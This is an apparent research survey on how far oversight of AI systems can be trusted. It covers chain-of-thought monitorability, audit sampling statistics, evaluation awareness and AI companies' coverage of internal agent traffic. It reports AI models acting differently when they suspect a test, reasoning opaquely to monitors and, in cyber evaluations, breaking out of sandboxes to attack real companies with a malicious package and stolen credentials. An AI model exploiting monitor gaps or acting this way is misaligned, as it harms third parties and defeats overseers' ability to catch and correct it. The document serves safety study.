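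The researchers tested whether the model worked through the hormone levels in writing and then silently applied the patient's sex or the thyroxine query at the end. They took reasoning that the model had produced without the fact and stopped it where the answer settled. Adding the fact to the prompt while keeping the model's internal record of its reasoning frozen produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the query. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning itself, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. The test covered only 13 patients for sex and 14 for the query.

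The omission may be innocent. Normal hormone levels can differ between men and women, and a doctor might compare a result with the male range without writing down that the patient is male. The researchers list this among several possible explanations and don't know which is right. They studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. The labelling is less of a worry, because the separate model that judged whether each chain of thought used a fact agreed with the researchers on 93 to 95 percent of nearly 500 labels.

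These results show that a monitor cannot always rely on the chain of thought, even when a model needs it to reach the answer. Reasoning may still become monitorable when the harmful part itself takes sustained thought. Bürger and colleagues think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues were very probably at Level 3.*m*, and they expect monitoring to work there if *m* is large enough. They have not tested this, although OpenAI's hidden mathematics problems fit it well.

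Whether a model's written reasoning exposes a harmful act depends, then, on how much thought the act requires, which may have little to do with how hard the task is. A model could spend a week on a research project, write thousands of pages of necessary reasoning, and alter one figure in the results without discussing it. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* makes the same objection to OpenAI's view that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. It compares the model to a revolutionary who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read, but who can still use it for train times as long as it doesn't mention the revolution.

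### Readable, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, while its monitorability depends on what an observer can work out from it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) includes both in its five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need to write out its reasoning, the text must be readable and faithful, the monitor must recognise harm in it, and reading it must add to what the monitor learns from the model's actions. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published some of the measurements needed to check these conditions, but none had published all of them.

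*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Three models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models marked each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label on 42 percent of the smallest model's analyses, whereas marking them all correct would have matched 53 percent. People had marked 34 of the three models' analyses incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those incorrect.

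In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside text would make a program set aside too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the flaw did not exist because the relevant functions all stop at the same null character. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the task was not hopeless.

Some evidence also suggested that the smallest model's written reasoning reflected its computation. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is far from proof that the reasoning was faithful, but the jury's failures aren't evidence that it was unfaithful.

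In their other experiment, by contrast, a monitor succeeded. The researchers told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the model chose that answer on 112 of 398 questions. The monitor then correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as changed or unchanged. But a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, so the monitor's success does not show that the reasoning was useful, let alone faithful. Most chains of thought in the selected set mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show how the expert's opinion affected the answer.

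A harder task can make signs of harm more visible in a model's reasoning without making a monitor more likely to catch the harm. Suppose that on easy tasks the chain of thought shows signs of harm in 20 percent of harmful cases, and the monitor recognises 90 percent of those signs. On hard tasks, signs appear in 90 percent of harmful cases, but the monitor recognises only 20 percent of them. The monitor catches 18 percent of the harm either way. Someone who measured only how often the reasoning revealed harm would think the hard tasks were far better supervised.

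Researchers often blur these distinctions. According to Li and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the papers on chain-of-thought reasoning in a 2025 survey by Fazl Barez and others treated the written reasoning as evidence that people could interpret the model. The share was higher for work on medicine and autonomous systems, where mistakes can do more harm.

### The explained share of a model's internals

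Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to rebuild those numbers from a small set of active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at what activates it, such as mentions of a city or mistakes in computer code.

The "share explained" often means the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces:

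share explained = 1 − (squared reconstruction error/total squared variation)

If the total variation is 100 units and the error is 10, the autoencoder explains 90 percent of the variation. But this measure gives the most weight to whatever varies most. A feature that is active on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to the total, so an autoencoder could miss it and still explain 90 percent. If that feature is active only when the model is planning to deceive someone, it matters more than the rest. An autoencoder can also explain a high share of the variation using features that nobody can describe.

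An attribution graph describes a single response. It shows which features were active on a prompt, how strongly each influenced the others, and how they led to the next word. It also contains error terms, which represent activity that the features fail to reproduce, so researchers can calculate how much of the influence on the output passes through features and how much through errors.

The best-known figure for these graphs comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which researchers at Anthropic reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure counts the prompts for which the researchers were satisfied with what they learned. It doesn't measure how much of the model they understood, or how much of its response to any one prompt. They said that even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they described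 were a small fraction of those at work.

Part of what the graphs left unexplained is in the error terms, which have no labels to interpret. The graphs also took as given which earlier words the model drew on, so they could not explain why it drew on them. The researchers had particular trouble with long prompts and long chains of internal reasoning. A harder problem may force a model to write out more of its reasoning, but its internal reasoning becomes harder to trace as the number of steps grows.

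The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that they chose the published examples partly because those examples worked. This does no harm if the aim is to show that a mechanism exists, since one good example is enough. But a dozen clear examples don't show that most of the model's behaviour is equally clear. To estimate how much of it is, researchers would have to draw prompts at random, decide in advance what would count as an explanation, and report every failure. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the set of prompts they sampled from.

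After their monitor succeeded on the questions with an expert's endorsement, Li and colleagues looked for the place in the model where the endorsement changed the answer. They copied activity from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, and measured how far the model moved back towards its original answer. They made seven attempts and published their failures. A scan across many places gave one encouraging result, but it disappeared under stricter tests of the selected places and on held-back cases. If they had published only the scan, it would have looked like a discovery. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

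Bürger and colleagues guarded against a similar error by choosing the facts with one set of 1,000 responses and scoring them with a separate 1,000. They scored only facts with a large measured effect, and some effects look large by chance. Using the same responses for both steps would have overstated *R* and made the chains of thought look less informative than they were.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a UK AISI report, describes developers starting to use probes in some products. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. More advanced methods for reading a model's internals are still experimental and, according to the report, too immature for broad use where safety depends on them. A probe can be useful without explaining anything else about the model, because it only has to recognise one kind of activity. But developers need examples of that activity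 to train and test the probe, and the most worrying kinds may have no confirmed examples.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Most of the evidence on written reasoning applies only if models keep reasoning in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, warns that this could depend on current training methods. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so the reward does not favour reasoning that people can follow. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could be worse, because the model might learn to write acceptable text that no longer reflects how it decides.

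UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, though people can still generally follow its reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers track such changes by rating chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) and averaging the ratings over tasks the model solves. That average could miss the least intelligible reasoning, since it leaves out the tasks that were too hard for the model.

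A bigger change would be for models to reason in their internal states and write little or nothing. Research models can already do this, and developers have a commercial reason to pursue it because putting every step into words is slow. Davies and Bearman say that nobody has confirmed such a design in a leading commercial model, but intermediate designs exist. One is recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token, so it can do more computation before writing anything.

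Sources disagree on whether such a design explains Astra's decline in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI uses a small amount of recurrent depth and believes the effect on monitorability is minimal. Davies and Bearman, writing later, say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence.

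According to the commentary, capability is probably not the whole explanation, because the decline is larger than earlier trends suggest. The commentary also notes that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had previously found that such training reduced a model's control. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a design choice or correct a training mistake, but if capability alone is responsible, every more capable model will be harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring models' thoughts to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

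Experts outside the company are also divided. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI interviewed 25 people from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations. They disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace readable text, and whether monitoring models' actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm without readable reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that whether monitoring actions is enough depends on the type of harm. Its monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning, but bad work looks much the same whether a model can't do better or is holding back on purpose.

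## Spot checks, audits and behaviour that changes under observation

The most direct way to learn about decisions that oversight missed is to check a few of them afterwards. These checks can be random audits, targeted audits of cases that look risky, or checks triggered by a complaint, an accident or an outside tip. Regulators of tax, pollution and accounting have long used such checks, and their records show how much each kind can establish.

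| Check | What it can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | The rate of recognisable harm in the whole group, with a margin of error | Harm that the checkers don't recognise, and very rare disasters |
| Targeted audit | The least harm there can have been | The rate among cases that nobody chose |
| Triggered check | The least harm there can have been, and how often earlier reviewers missed harm of this kind | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

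It is hard to estimate a system's rate of harmful decisions from complaints, because not every harmful decision leads to one. Suppose users make 12 justified complaints. If one harmful decision in four leads to a complaint, there were about 48 harmful decisions, but if one in two does, there were about 24. The share that leads to complaints also depends on the type of harm. A customer who pays twice for one order will probably complain, while a job applicant wrongly screened out by a system may never find out.

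Complaints can still show how well routine reviews work. If complaints uncover ten harmful decisions that reviewers had already read, and the reviewers had flagged only four of them, their detection rate for that kind of harm is about 40 percent.

### When 500 checks find nothing

In the running example, reviewers have covered 95,000 of 100,000 decisions and found 19 harmful ones. Suppose they now check a random 500 of the other 5,000 and find none harmful. If a share *p* of those 5,000 decisions is harmful, the chance of drawing 500 harmless ones is about (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/500. This is an example of the rule of three. If *n* random checks find nothing, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Here the limit is 0.6 percent, so up to 30 harmful decisions may remain. The exact limit is 28, because the reviewers drew a tenth of the group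 without drawing any decision twice.

The 500 checks cut the worst-case bound from 5,000 harmful decisions to 30, which is a large improvement. But 30 harmful decisions would still mean a risk ratio of 30, and most of the harm comes from uncovered decisions once the ratio passes 19. Ruling that out would take about 790 checks that found no harmful decision. It is almost impossible to show by sampling that the uncovered decisions are no more dangerous than the covered ones. At equal risk, only one of the 5,000 uncovered decisions would be harmful, and reviewers would have to check 4,750 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even if that decision were a catastrophe, a random sample of 500 would miss it nine times out of ten.

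These limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful decision they read. The chance of catching a harmful decision is the chance that it is checked multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it as harmful. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful decisions they read, 500 checks are as informative as 250 perfect ones, and the limit doubles.

| Detection rate | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful decisions that may remain |
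|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 30 |
| 50% | 1.2% | 60 |
| 25% | 2.4% | 120 |
| 2% | 30% | 1,500 |

In every row, the reviewers checked 500 decisions and found no harm. To learn which row applies, the organisation needs separate evidence about its reviewers. It could mix decisions it already knows to be harmful into the sample and count how many the reviewers flag, although this works only if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

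### What random tax audits missed

US tax auditors seem to have detected only about 2 percent of one kind of evasion. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The IRS had deliberately oversampled high earners, so the researchers weighted the results to match the population.

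Auditors found that American taxpayers had failed to report 4.0 percent of their true income. The rate they detected was around 4 to 5 percent across most of the income distribution but only 0.6 percent among the top 0.01 percent of earners.

Each year, the IRS's targeted audits reached about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent and led auditors to recommend $967 million in additional tax. Even if everyone else in that group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 percent of the tax it owed, while the random audits suggested less than 0.05 percent. Sampling error could explain part of this gap. But if the targeted audits had found half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have indicated twice as much evasion as the targeted audits found, and Guyton and colleagues can rule that out with high confidence.

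Outside information revealed some of what the random audits had missed. From 2008, the US government took legal action against foreign banks, obtained records of hidden accounts and let taxpayers who came forward avoid criminal prosecution. The researchers compiled lists of people who then disclosed offshore accounts and checked whether the IRS had previously audited any of them at random. It had audited 187 people who first reported such accounts between 2009 and 2011, and had noticed unreported foreign accounts in fewer than five cases.

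Auditors probably hadn't looked for foreign accounts for most of those 187, because random audits did not specifically examine such accounts before the 2009 tax year. But auditors had checked for them with 98 participants in the disclosure programme, and flagged fewer than five of those participants too. The detection rates were therefore at most about 2 percent for the 187 and 4 percent for the 98.

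The samples are small and leave out some of the auditors' successes, since people the IRS had already caught had nothing left to disclose. To allow for this, the researchers also looked at the full random sample. Auditors found offshore evasion there far less often than people later confessed to it. Among the top 0.01 percent of earners, nearly 7 percent appeared on the lists of people who came forward, which include only some of the evaders.

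Random selection did not cause these failures. A smaller programme audited randomly chosen private businesses directly, instead of starting from their owners' personal tax returns. It found that about 20 percent of net business income went unreported, five times as much as the individual audits had detected. Guyton and colleagues stress that the limits they found come from the audit procedures of that period and need not apply to random audits in general.

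The UNC Tax Center's *New Research Suggests IRS Underestimates Tax Evasion by Wealthiest Filers* points out that estimates from random audits usually assume that auditors find nearly all evasion or miss the same share of it everywhere. If auditors missed half of all evasion in every income group, the total would be too low but the comparison between groups would still be right. When they miss far more in one group, the comparison can rank the groups in the wrong order. Adding estimates of undetected evasion raised total unreported income by only 11 to 29 percent, depending on the assumptions, but it raised the top 1 percent's share of that income from 11 percent to between 20 and 44 percent.

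These findings support the second premise of the four-step argument, that what makes a decision hard to check also makes it more likely to do harm. Guyton and colleagues suggest that if concealment has a fixed cost, it is worthwhile only for people with a lot of tax to evade. The IRS's higher audit rates for top earners make it more attractive to them. The evasion was hard to find because the people with the most to hide had concealed it. An AI system's mistakes are often hard to check for reasons other than concealment, so the tax evidence is mainly relevant to deliberate misbehaviour.

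### Inspectors who choose where to look

A field experiment in India gives some of the best evidence against the first premise, that oversight reaches the decisions easiest to check. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes this experiment with an environmental regulator that normally chose which industrial plants to inspect. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, explains in its summary that inspectors who choose may neglect some plants, which can then pollute without fear of a penalty. But they may also use their discretion to concentrate on the worst polluters.

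The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more often than before. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on visits they chose themselves, and the researchers suspect this poor targeting explains the weak effect.

When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they went to the ones they thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the most visited might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The estimate comes from simulations with an economic model that used data from the experiment.

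The inspectors did better than chance, but the researchers describe the regulator's information about pollution as poor, so some of the plants it rarely visited may have been dirty ones with a good reputation. AI developers face a similar problem when they direct reviewers to whatever a monitor flags as suspicious.

Targeted checks find more harm than random ones, but they don't show how much harm there is overall. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 uncovered decisions are harmful. A random sample of 500 would contain two of them on average, from which reviewers could estimate the total, with a wide margin of error. If reviewers knew enough to choose 500 decisions that included ten of the harmful ones, they could prevent or repair five times as much damage. But they would know only that at least ten decisions were harmful, and the other 4,500 could include no harmful decisions or hundreds.

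Reviewers can divide their time between decisions that look risky and decisions that look ordinary. Suppose 400 of 5,000 decisions look risky. Reviewers check 300 of those at random and find nine harmful ones, which suggests about 12 in all. They also check 200 of the 4,600 ordinary-looking decisions and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1.5 percent of that group, or 69 decisions, may still be harmful. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the ordinary-looking decisions.

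### Inspecting the auditors

The US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), selects some audits for inspection because of their risk and others at random. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits by one large firm. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that focuses on current risks and emerging topics chose the other four. The report states that the selection "does not constitute a representative sample" of the firm's audits. Inspectors also read only some parts of each audit, generally those that are complex or especially prone to error. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* adds that a report gives no assurance that a firm's work is free of deficiencies beyond those described in the report.

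In three of the 64 audits, Deloitte had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. All three were among the 48 audits that inspectors chose for risk, so the deficiency rate in that group was 6 percent. None of the 12 audits chosen at random had such a deficiency. This is only weak evidence that the inspectors know where to look and that the firm's other audits are mostly sound, because with so few random checks the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

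In 2023, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in 21 percent of the audits they chose for risk (nine of 42) and in the same share of the others (three of 14). These samples are too small to show either that targeting failed that year or that the firm's riskier-looking audits were worse than its others.

The PCAOB has considered using some random selection to better estimate how common deficiencies are, a possibility James Doty raised when he was its chairman (Whitehouse, 2015). At present, the stated purpose of its random picks is to make inspections less predictable.

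Even the trend in a series of inspections is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest fall at one in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the regulator may have become more lenient after the government cut its budget and replaced most of its board. The author suspects leniency but acknowledges that this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

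The share of inspected audits reported as deficient equals the share that are actually deficient multiplied by the chance that inspectors find a deficiency and keep it in the final report. If 20 percent of inspected audits were deficient in both years, a fall in that chance from 100 to 40 percent would produce the reported drop to 8 percent. Similarly, if a company reports fewer harmful actions by its AI agents each quarter, the agents may be taking fewer such actions or the company may be detecting a smaller share of them. The company can tell which only by measuring the detection rate separately.

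### Cleaner air on monitored days

In the cases so far, the people or decisions under audit did not change between being chosen and being checked, but in air pollution monitoring they apparently did. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many of its monitoring sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, because daily measurement costs about twice as much, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. The dates rotate through every day of the week, so the measurements should represent the whole year fairly well if nobody reacts to the schedule.

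Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested this with satellite data from 2001 to 2013, which covered the days when the monitors were off. Around sites on the one-in-six schedule, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared where a monitor had closed. These comparisons make the weather and the working week unlikely explanations.

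The average gap was only 1.6 percent, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It rose above 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had recently been good. The measurements were therefore least accurate when they were most likely to affect a decision. Zou also found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings about air quality on monitored days. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

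The satellite took one reading each morning of all the air above a ten-by-ten-kilometre area, so its readings only approximate what a monitor on the ground would have recorded. But it covered monitored and unmonitored days in the same way, as the comparison requires.

Pollution monitors also sometimes record nothing on days when they should be running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for gaps that coincided with pollution alerts and found clusters of monitors with such gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. An analyst who assumed that the missing days were like the rest would have underestimated pollution there.

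### Models that recognise a test

Much of what developers know about a model's dangerous tendencies comes from evaluations, which are tests they run in artificial settings. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell these tests from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. In 2025, in the first large study of this kind, Joe Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.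 The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores don't show how fast the ability is growing.

Some of the models' apparent skill at telling tests from real use may come from irrelevant clues. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that had written a real conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Every model they tested rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers partly corrected for this, but they also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

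A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. One way to find out is to look in its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their instructions, found an extremely low rate. The rate clearly depends on the test as well as the model.

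A model may suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model showed signs of privately considering that it might be in a test.

The share was much lower when counted by conversation turn. Internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5 percent of turns, the text alone in 0.8 percent, and both in 0.3 percent. Another 9.4 percent were unclear. Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed over 95 percent of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal method gave no clear signal in nearly three-quarters of the turns where the model expressed awareness in writing. The two methods together probably still miss some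 cases.

A fall in how often models mention being tested may therefore be no improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that this model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicts that later models will recognise tests better and say so less. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

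Developers have already lost some evidence about severe harm because of this problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it recognised them as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model's alignment for a similar reason.

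### How far behaviour changes

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Researchers investigate this by steering the model, which means altering its internal activity to strengthen or weaken a particular idea. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to take harmful actions in some cases when researchers made it less likely to express awareness of being tested. The tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

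*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for a 49-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Steering the model towards thinking about tests lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, but steering it away from such thoughts hardly changed the score. If thinking about tests had been lowering the original score, steering away from it should have raised the score, so the original measurement was probably sound. Before any steering, only 0.8 percent of the model's responses contained words that suggested awareness of being tested. A model that thought about tests more often might have had a misleadingly low score.

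Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes reasoned that a prompt was testing how well it followed instructions, and sometimes that the prompt was testing its limits. The model complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is a little worse than the test results.

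The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model does harm in 1 percent of cases when it suspects nothing, never does harm when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test in 29 percent of evaluations, developers will measure a harm rate of 0.71 percent, a tolerable error. If it suspects one in 95 percent, they will measure 0.05 percent, a twentieth of the true rate.

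Models may also suspect a test during real use, which reduces the difference between their behaviour in tests and in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If an unusual task makes a model suspicious, it will probably do so in real use too, so the evaluation can still represent real behaviour. Clues that exist only in the test environment are a bigger problem. To tell the two apart, the researchers collected records of real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code.

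### Checks that a system cannot predict

Reweighting can't correct for behaviour that depends on observation. A system may decide differently when it expects a check, and data from checks it expected show only how it behaves in that case. Suppose that, among the 5,000 uncovered decisions, one would be harmful if the system expected a check and 20 if it did not. If the system expected checks on all 95,000 covered decisions, an analyst could reweight them perfectly by length, topic and user and still estimate only one harmful decision among the uncovered ones.

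Choosing cases at random isn't enough if the system can identify the chosen cases beforehand, as the EPA's schedule illustrates. Reviewers have to draw the sample after the decisions are made, from records the system produced without any information about which ones they would read. In the example, a random sample of 500 such records would contain two of the 20 harmful decisions on average. It would still have a 12 percent chance of containing none, and reviewers who rarely found harmful decisions would be more likely to miss any it did contain.

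The selection also has to stay secret until the work is finished. The PCAOB gives firms no say in which audits it inspects, but CFO, a trade publication, reported that six auditors at KPMG had improperly received advance information about inspections from a PCAOB employee. If a firm knows which files inspectors will open, those files no longer represent the rest, no matter how the regulator chose them.

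In principle, unpredictable checks can also improve behaviour, because a system that can't tell which decisions somebody will read risks being caught whenever it misbehaves. But the Indian plants barely improved when the regulator doubled inspections by adding random visits. Whether an AI system would respond depends on what it has learned to expect and whether being caught makes any difference to it, so a developer would have to measure the effect.

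Developers can also make their tests more like real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last response and having a new model write its own. This preserves the users' actual requests but doesn't remove every clue that the model is being tested. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the final messages in each conversation, which model had written the original still affected how realistic the conversation looked.

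Random checks of real use find harm only after it has happened, and ordinary work may give a model few opportunities to cause the worst kinds. Developers have to stage such opportunities to learn in advance what the model would do, and the more extreme the situation, the easier it may be for the model to recognise it as a test.

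## Monitoring of AI agents inside companies: coverage figures and what they missed

AI companies let their own agents work on code, training runs and security systems, so the agents have opportunities to cause serious harm in the course of real work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures for how much of this internal activity they monitor, and both disclosed failures.

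### What the companies count

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything each agent had seen, written and done, and serious cases went to staff within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1 percent came mainly from custom-built tools and agents running on employees' own machines.

The figure covers only coding traffic, so it leaves out agents that do other kinds of work. The unmonitored 0.1 percent of coding traffic would have to be 999 times as harmful as the rest to account for half the harm, but it is not a random sample. People who build their own tools may be doing unusual work, and those tools may lack the standard restrictions.

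OpenAI's monitor had caught agents trying to get around restrictions and to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming. The evidence for its detection rate was weaker than for its coverage. It had flagged everything that employees reported independently, plus some things they had not reported, but this is a weak test because employees report only what they notice. An OpenAI model may also make the same mistakes as the OpenAI agents it checks. The company tries to reduce this risk by running several monitors, including older models, on each task.

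Anthropic's August risk report, which Zvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives separate coverage rates for different kinds of internal traffic rather than a single figure.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
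| Prompts and outputs in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anything the output-only monitor flags also goes to the other monitor. The rates apply to most but not all internal users. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use, although it logs most of that use.

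Combining these rates into one percentage requires knowing how much traffic falls in each row. Coverage also depends on what is sampled. If the system samples individual requests at random at a rate of 0.2 percent, it has an even chance of picking at least one from a task that takes 346 requests. An agent's prompt usually contains its earlier steps, so one late request might reveal most of the task. But a harmful act that takes a single request has only a 1 in 500 chance of being picked.

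Even when a company monitors its AI agents, some harmful actions may never reach staff who could act on them. Anthropic filters its monitor's alarms, and staff then read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) a week. According to Zvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the true ones. If the system sampled 25 percent of some kind of harmful action, the monitor recognised 90 percent of those, and the filter kept 45 percent of the ones flagged, staff would see about 10 percent of the harmful actions.

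*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. This suggests that the company understands its system well, but also that the system's known weaknesses are a bigger concern than the new ones.

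### The cyber evaluations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

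All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner had left internet access open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, published a malicious package on the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get deeper into a security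 company's infrastructure.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic has since explained that its monitoring of evaluations had a gap because it watched some high-risk ones in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

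The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that all the incidents happened in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. Anthropic's account does not confirm this, because it gives that rate for a category of internal traffic and gives no rate for evaluations. One of the incidents the commentary refers to took place in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, which is hard to describe as internal to Anthropic.

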